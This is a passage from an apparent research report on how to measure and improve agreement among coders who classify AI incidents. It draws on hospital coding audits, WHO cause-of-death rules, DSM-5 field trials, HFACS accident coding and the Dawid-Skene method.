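
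These requirements are sensible, and several match the content-analysis procedure, but the policy does not require contributors to measure agreement between coders. AIID therefore has to judge whether definitions are clear by reading them, and two people working separately often apply a seemingly clear definition differently. Peer review is a poor substitute for measuring agreement, since about a quarter of the content analyses that Lovejoy and colleagues surveyed were published in leading journals without a reliability check.

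AIID also prefers taxonomies that contributors have already applied to all the relevant incidents. This helps readers, but a contributor could meet the preference by having one person or language model label each incident once.

AIID could fix this by asking contributors to test their taxonomy on about 150 randomly chosen incidents, using at least two coders who did not write it. Contributors would submit each coder's original labels and the agreement for every category. At ten minutes per incident, the test would take each coder about 25 hours. AIID could ask for a smaller test whenever a contributor changed a definition or replaced the person or model that assigned the labels.

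## What medical coding and accident reporting offer

Hospitals, death registries and accident investigators classify events for the same reason people use AI incident databases, which is to find out what happened. Hospitals, registries and investigators can often check a label against better evidence than a news report. They also have to decide which of several causes to count, and they do this many thousands of times a year.

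### Checking hospital codes against patients' records

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay, and a medical coder assigns each diagnosis in it a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Longer codes are more specific. *Diagnostic consistency between admission and discharge of pediatric cases* gives the example of T23, a burn of the wrist and hand. T23.2 means a second-degree burn, and T23.212A adds the left thumb and the stage of treatment. Two coders can therefore agree on the first three characters and disagree on the rest.

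Hospitals look for coding mistakes by having someone code the records again. *Impact of Inaccurate Clinical Coding on Financial Outcome* describes an audit in Najran, Saudi Arabia, in which staff recoded the full health records under the same rules, compared the new codes with the originals, and calculated how each change affected the charges. Many health systems pay hospitals according to diagnosis, so someone usually has a financial reason to fund such audits. AI incident databases have no obvious equivalent incentive.

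*Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* reports a much larger audit, of 133,922 cases from Greek hospitals. The results depended heavily on what the auditors compared.

| What the auditors compared | Cases in which they disagreed with the original coding |
|---|---|
| Medical or surgical category | 0.75% |
| Main diagnosis | 6.61% |
| Payment group | 6.7% |
| Procedure | 17.62% |
| Secondary diagnosis | 27.63% |

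The high figure for secondary diagnoses suggests that when people can record several harms for an AI incident, the second and third need the most checking. All the percentages depend on the auditors having been right, which a second auditor could test by recoding some of the same cases.

*Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* found errors in 105 of 445 records (23.6%) at a Malaysian teaching hospital. The auditors marked each record as a whole correct or incorrect, so the error rate doesn't show that Malaysian coders are less accurate than Greek ones.

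Even careful coding may not give researchers the information they need. In *Reason for hospitalization contrasting adjudication versus ICD-10-CM coding among persons with HIV*, experts decided why patients needed each of 302 hospital stays, and researchers compared those decisions with the ICD codes. The two agreed completely for 72.5% of stays and partly for another 13.9%. For 17 stays, the codes could not express the reason, most often because several conditions from different categories overlapped. People who code AI incidents have the same difficulty when a form allows only one harm.

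Software can also assign very different codes from those a human coder would. Sandhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing terminology mappings to ICD-10 coded data in Discharge Abstract Database (DAD)*, examined 498,834 hospital records from Alberta, Canada. Codes that software derived from doctors' lists of patients' problems matched the coders' codes only 43.4% of the time, even at the broad three-character level. Some of that gap probably arises because doctors keep these lists to treat patients, while coders summarise the whole hospital stay.

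AI databases could copy the recoding audit almost unchanged, with a second person working from the original reports.

### Choosing one cause of death from several

A death certificate often lists several conditions, but most mortality tables count each death once. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore has rules for selecting the underlying cause, which is the one that started the events leading to death.

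The certificate's layout makes this easier. In Part 1, the doctor writes the final condition on the top line and, on each line below, whatever caused the condition above it. Part 2 is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of that chain. Suppose Part 1 lists pneumonia, then a hip fracture, then a fall at home, and Part 2 lists diabetes. The fall could have led to everything above it, so it is the underlying cause. If the condition on the bottom line could not have caused the others, the coder looks for the condition that started the chain leading to the one on the top line.

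Further rules can change the result. For example, when a certificate gives high blood pressure as the cause of a stroke, coders must select the stroke. This choice is partly a convention, but all coders follow it.

Software now applies many of these rules. According to *Linking death registration and survey data*, a program called Iris converts each phrase on a death certificate into an ICD code, then uses decision tables to select the underlying cause. It also explains in writing how it applied WHO's rules, and human coders take over when it fails. *The Swedish cause of death register* reports that Sweden has used software to help select the underlying cause since 1987, and that Iris fully codes about half of Swedish death certificates. In *Estimating Excess Mortality Due to Prostate, Breast, and Uterus Cancer*, a study of cancer deaths in Peru, Iris found an underlying cause for 70% of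 records, and a trained coder handled the rest.

Unlike a language model, a decision table always selects the same cause of death from the same codes, and anyone can look up why. But it can't correct a badly completed certificate, and *Identification of pneumonia and influenza deaths using the death certificate pipeline* notes that the people who complete certificates vary substantially in how they interpret the definitions.

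An AI database could divide the work in a similar way. A coder or language model would list an incident's harms in order, and a fixed rule would select the primary one. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, unequal treatment led to false accusations, then to debt, and some children ended up in foster care. A rule that followed WHO's principle would select unequal treatment, while one that selected the most severe harm might choose family separation. Under either rule, coders who agreed on the sequence of harms would agree on the label.

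The start of the chain is more useful for prevention, and the most severe harm for comparing damage. Under Jiao and colleagues' rules for incidents involving children, coders instead record the final outcome and the failure closest to it. A database that kept the whole chain would let users apply whichever rule suited them. US mortality data already work this way. *Are contributory causes of death in part 2 of the death certificate* uses the other conditions on each certificate to study how diseases combine to cause death.

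A chain also allows a fairer measure of agreement. *Automated comparison of last hospital main diagnosis and underlying cause of death* compared the main diagnosis from the last hospital stay with the underlying cause of death for about 298,000 people who died in French hospitals. The two labels were similar for 40.2% of them. For another 48.6%, the labels formed a sequence that Iris's rules accepted, so both could be correct. The labels were unrelated for only 8.5%, and the underlying cause was uninformative for the remaining 2.7%.

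Researchers could apply the same principle to the Dutch scandal and treat "unequal treatment" and "financial loss" as consistent labels. They would first need a table of which AI harms can plausibly lead to which others. The measure would be worthless if the table listed nearly every pair, because almost any two labels would then count as consistent.

### Testing diagnoses before adopting them

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes how the American Psychiatric Association tested selected diagnoses on patients before publishing DSM-5. The trials enrolled 2,246 patients at 11 sites, and over 86% of them had two diagnostic interviews, between four hours and two weeks apart. A different clinician conducted each interview without knowing the earlier diagnosis. The 279 clinicians had about as much training as any clinician could expect after publication.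 The association ran the trials centrally so that the groups proposing the changes would not evaluate their own work.

For a rare disorder affecting 5% of patients, a site would have needed to sample 560 patients at random to find the 28 cases required for a reasonably precise kappa. The organisers instead aimed to sample about 50 patients from each group likely to have a target diagnosis, then weighted the results to reflect the clinic's usual mix of patients.

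*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives the results, including these for adults:

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
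| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | 0.19, −0.04 |

The two sites that tested bipolar I disorder used the same criteria, but their confidence intervals did not overlap. A good result from one team is therefore weak evidence that another team will do as well, and most AI taxonomies have been tested by only one team each.

The association called a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, point out that leading researchers in the 1970s accepted only values above 0.7. Of the 15 adult diagnoses with precise enough results, only major neurocognitive disorder would have met that standard.

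Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis, was left out of DSM-5. Major depression stayed despite its kappa of 0.28, and the working group had decided to keep the
existing criteria for it, according to *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*. Doctors, insurers and researchers already relied on the major depression diagnosis, which is a good reason to test AI categories before anyone depends on them.

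WHO tested the mental disorder categories in ICD-11, the latest edition of its classification, on a larger scale. The field studies involved 19,000 professionals from 165 countries, according to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*. To measure reliability, WHO had two clinicians attend the same interview. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* reports that reliability for most psychotic disorders was markedly better than under ICD-10.

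Two raters agree more easily when they attend the same interview, because a patient may say different things in separate interviews. Most reliability tests on AI incidents also make agreement easier, because both coders receive the same reports. A stricter test would give each coder only an event's name and date and have them find the reports themselves, as editors of separate databases do.

However, people can disagree even when they have identical information. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases from a list of 30 disorders. Alpha was 0.48, which means that two doctors would choose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. For the bipolar case, 94% chose the intended diagnosis, but for the three schizophrenia cases, between 37% and 54% did. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly more often. Classifying AI incidents from news reports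 is a similar task, so this result suggests that hiring more experienced coders may not help much if the categories are hard to tell apart.

Coders also need time to learn a new system. *Field testing a new ICD coding system* describes a project in Calgary, Canada, in which coders applied ICD-11 to hospital records that already had ICD-10 codes. After they practised on 60 records, kappa for the broad code of the main condition was 0.88. The average time per record fell from 23.6 to 9.9 minutes over nine months. The project produced 2,896 records with both sets of codes, which researchers can use to estimate how much the new system changes the statistics.

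### Agreement on events and on causes

Accident researchers often find that people agree about what happened but not about why. *The creation of a new minor event coding system*, by Davies, Wallace and colleagues, found that an existing system in a high-risk British industry produced replicable data, but that its conclusions about causes failed a reliability test.

The results from studies of medical errors are more complicated. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers independently classified 40 hospital investigations. *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* examined patients' records in the Netherlands. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* cites an earlier test on reports from several kinds of hospital department.

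| Setting | What reviewers judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital investigations | Type of incident | 0.95 |
| Hospital investigations | What went wrong, in more detail | 0.82 |
| Dutch general practice | Whether a preventable adverse event occurred | 0.58 |
| Dutch general practice | Type of incident | 0.64 |
| Dutch general practice | Severity of harm | 0.63 |
| Dutch general practice | First cause recorded | 0.74 |
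| Hospital departments | Number of root causes | 0.45 |
| Hospital departments | Broad category of each root cause | 0.70 |
| Hospital departments | Narrow category of each root cause | 0.63 |

In the Dutch general practices, reviewers agreed more about the cause than about the severity. In the hospital departments, they agreed fairly well on how to classify a root cause but much less on how many root causes there were. Identifying causes may therefore be harder than classifying them. Reliability tests that give coders a list of causes don't test that first step, and neither did the AI studies in which a language model first extracted the facts.

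Similarly, the study of hospital investigations did not measure agreement on contributing factors. Only one researcher coded them in each report, with weekly discussions of unclear cases, so the kappas of 0.95 and 0.82 apply only to the type of incident.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether there was any harm. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners (GPs) looked for avoidable harm in prisoners' medical notes. They agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. That means they disagreed about roughly 245 cases and, if they reported harm at similar rates, both saw it in only about 23. When the GPs disagreed with the study team, they had often reported harm where the team saw poor care that had not hurt anyone. Distinguishing AI incidents from hazards also requires judging whether harm occurred.

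Deciding whether a drug caused a patient's reaction is much like deciding whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) describes two methods as the most widely used. In the WHO-UMC system, from WHO's monitoring centre in Uppsala, an assessor compares the case with written criteria for categories such as "certain", "possible" and "unlikely". With the Naranjo scale, the assessor scores the answers to ten questions, including whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again.

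Detailed questions help only if someone has the answers. In *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital. For four of the scale's ten questions, the answer was "unknown" more than 85% of the time. A similar questionnaire for AI incidents would probably get even more "unknown" answers.

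The Liverpool tool is a newer alternative. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors applied it to 37 published cases. Overall kappa was 0.43, but kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.31 to 0.96, so a test of only the best pair would have suggested almost perfect agreement.

Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, compared the Liverpool tool with the WHO-UMC system because the high agreement reported for the Liverpool tool had come from its developers. Four raters who had not developed the tool assessed 48 pairs of drugs and reactions. Because the design was randomised, they did not need to wait between using the two methods. Researchers could use the same design to compare two AI taxonomies.

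The Naranjo question about repeated exposure has a useful equivalent for AI. An investigator can sometimes send the same prompts to the same version of a model and see whether it gives the same dangerous answer. This can show that the model tends to give that answer, but not that the answer caused the harm.

Aviation has the most thorough test of how people classify causes. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts causes into four levels, from unsafe acts by people such as pilots to organisational influences, as *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* explains. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) had 125 trained coders classify 95 causes from real accident reports in several industries.

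Alpha was 0.79 for the four levels and 0.67 for the 19 categories within them. For individual categories, it ranged from 0.46 for "decision error" to 0.82 for "physical environment". Three of the five weakest categories concerned supervision. The coders worked under favourable conditions, because they received five examples for each category and someone had already extracted the causes from the reports.

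After two weeks, 59 of the coders classified the same causes again. On average, they chose the same category as before for 78% of causes, whereas two different coders had matched on 69%. Much of the disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals who are unsure and would answer differently on another day. Having incident coders recode some of their own earlier items, as Lacy and colleagues advise, would show whether this is true of them too.

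HFACS was less reliable in Olsen's (2011) *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, in which air traffic controllers and human factors specialists coded 14 military air traffic reports. Both groups had similarly low agreement on categories, so specialist knowledge did not solve the problem. Olsen also doubted that published HFACS studies were comparable, because their methods and reporting varied. In 2013, Olsen published a review of how researchers had tested incident coding systems in dangerous industries.

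Later work is more encouraging. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS) (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) found that most of 14 published papers reported acceptable reliability. Reliability was higher when coders had more training and when researchers made fewer changes to the original system. Two of the three reviewers, Wiegmann and Shappell, had developed HFACS, so an outside review would be useful. According to the University of New South Wales, recommendations from Olsen's doctoral research raised reliability by more than 20 per cent at every level of a classification system.

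Revising a system can also make part of it worse. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* tested a tool for classifying errors in surgical deaths, refined it, and retested it on 430 more cases. Kappa rose for five of six measures but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for errors in situational awareness (failures to notice or understand what was happening). A team that revises an AI taxonomy should therefore retest every category, including those it did not mean to change.

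Fine categories were less reliable than broad ones in nearly all this work. *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers* found the same for accidents during outdoor activities, where risk managers could identify causes but had trouble choosing the more detailed codes. Jiao and colleagues' alphas of 0.73 for harms to children and 0.67 for failures are similar to many of these results. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but careful coders of AI incidents do not seem unusually unreliable, since moderate agreement about causes is common even in fields with decades of practice.

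### Estimating error rates without an answer key

When several coders have labelled the same incidents and nobody knows which labels are right, a method Dawid and Skene published in 1979 can estimate both the correct labels and each coder's error rates. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from the recorded answers.

*DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos of people's emotional states, describes the steps:

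1. Estimate the correct label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each coder's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The error rates form a table for each coder, showing how often that coder chooses each category when a given category is correct. The method can therefore allow for someone who calls too many incidents malicious. In step 3, the probability that category k is correct is proportional to:

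share of items in k × the probability, for each coder in turn, of giving the label they gave if k were correct

Suppose three coders judge whether the harm in 1,000 incidents was intentional. Half of the incidents are intentional, and each coder is as accurate on intentional incidents as on unintentional ones. Coder A agrees with B and with C on 68% of incidents each, but B and C agree with each other on only 58%. A is probably the most accurate, because when coders judge independently, the more accurate ones tend to agree with others more often.

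In this simple case, the accuracies a and b of any two coders follow from their agreement:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The left side is 0.36 for A and B, 0.36 for A and C, and 0.16 for B and C. If all three coders do better than guessing, the only solution is that A is right 95% of the time and B and C are each right 70% of the time.

The general method reaches this answer gradually. It first uses the majority vote to estimate that A is 89% accurate and the others are each 79% accurate. When only A answers "intentional", the estimated chance that A is right rises from 36% at the start to 78% by the end. The final labels are 95% accurate, compared with 89% for a simple majority vote.

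This works only if the coders behave consistently and make their errors independently of each other, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Suppose B and C are language models that are still right 70% of the time but share many of their mistakes, so that they now agree with each other on 90% of incidents. The same calculation gives B and C an accuracy of about 95% and A an accuracy of about 70%, even though A is actually more accurate than either of them. The error can't be detected from the labels, because with three coders and a yes/no question the wrong estimates fit them perfectly.

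*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests the method for combining several language models that may have different biases. It also describes GLAD, an extension that estimates how difficult each item is and can help when coders make mistakes on the same items because those items are hard. But neither method can reliably detect a misleading headline that leads most of the models to the same wrong answer.

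Dawid and Skene's method is therefore risky as the only check on a vote among language models. A team could use it to find coders with unusual habits, then check the estimated error rates against human labels for a random sample. The method is also poorly suited to questions that depend on values. If 40% of people consider a wrongful arrest severe, it will treat either them or the other 60% as mistaken.

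### What incident coders have to do without

A hospital auditor can check the patient's record, although the Greek auditors marked 29% of files as incomplete. Someone auditing an AI incident usually has only the news reports that the first coder read. They can find details that the coder missed, but they can't show that the reports were wrong. Some incidents later lead to a court judgment or an official investigation, and a database's maintainers could recode those to see how often the new evidence changes a label. These incidents are probably more serious than average, so the result would not apply to the whole collection.

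AI incidents also have no one to certify the cause, as a doctor does for a death. Reporters don't have to put events in causal order or separate the main cause from contributing ones, so coders have to work out the causal chain. Databases that accept public submissions could include a field for this chain on the form, with a source for each step. Submitters would sometimes be wrong, but coders would have a stated chain to check.

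The third difference is that AI categories change often. The ICD changes too, and Sweden's register updates its software and decision tables every year, but coders everywhere can follow the same published rules. AI databases use different taxonomies and may revise them whenever a new technology appears. Decision tables for AI harms could be out of date before anyone has tested them properly, and coders would have to keep relearning the categories. Databases could reduce this problem by changing their main categories on one fixed date each year and collecting proposals in between.
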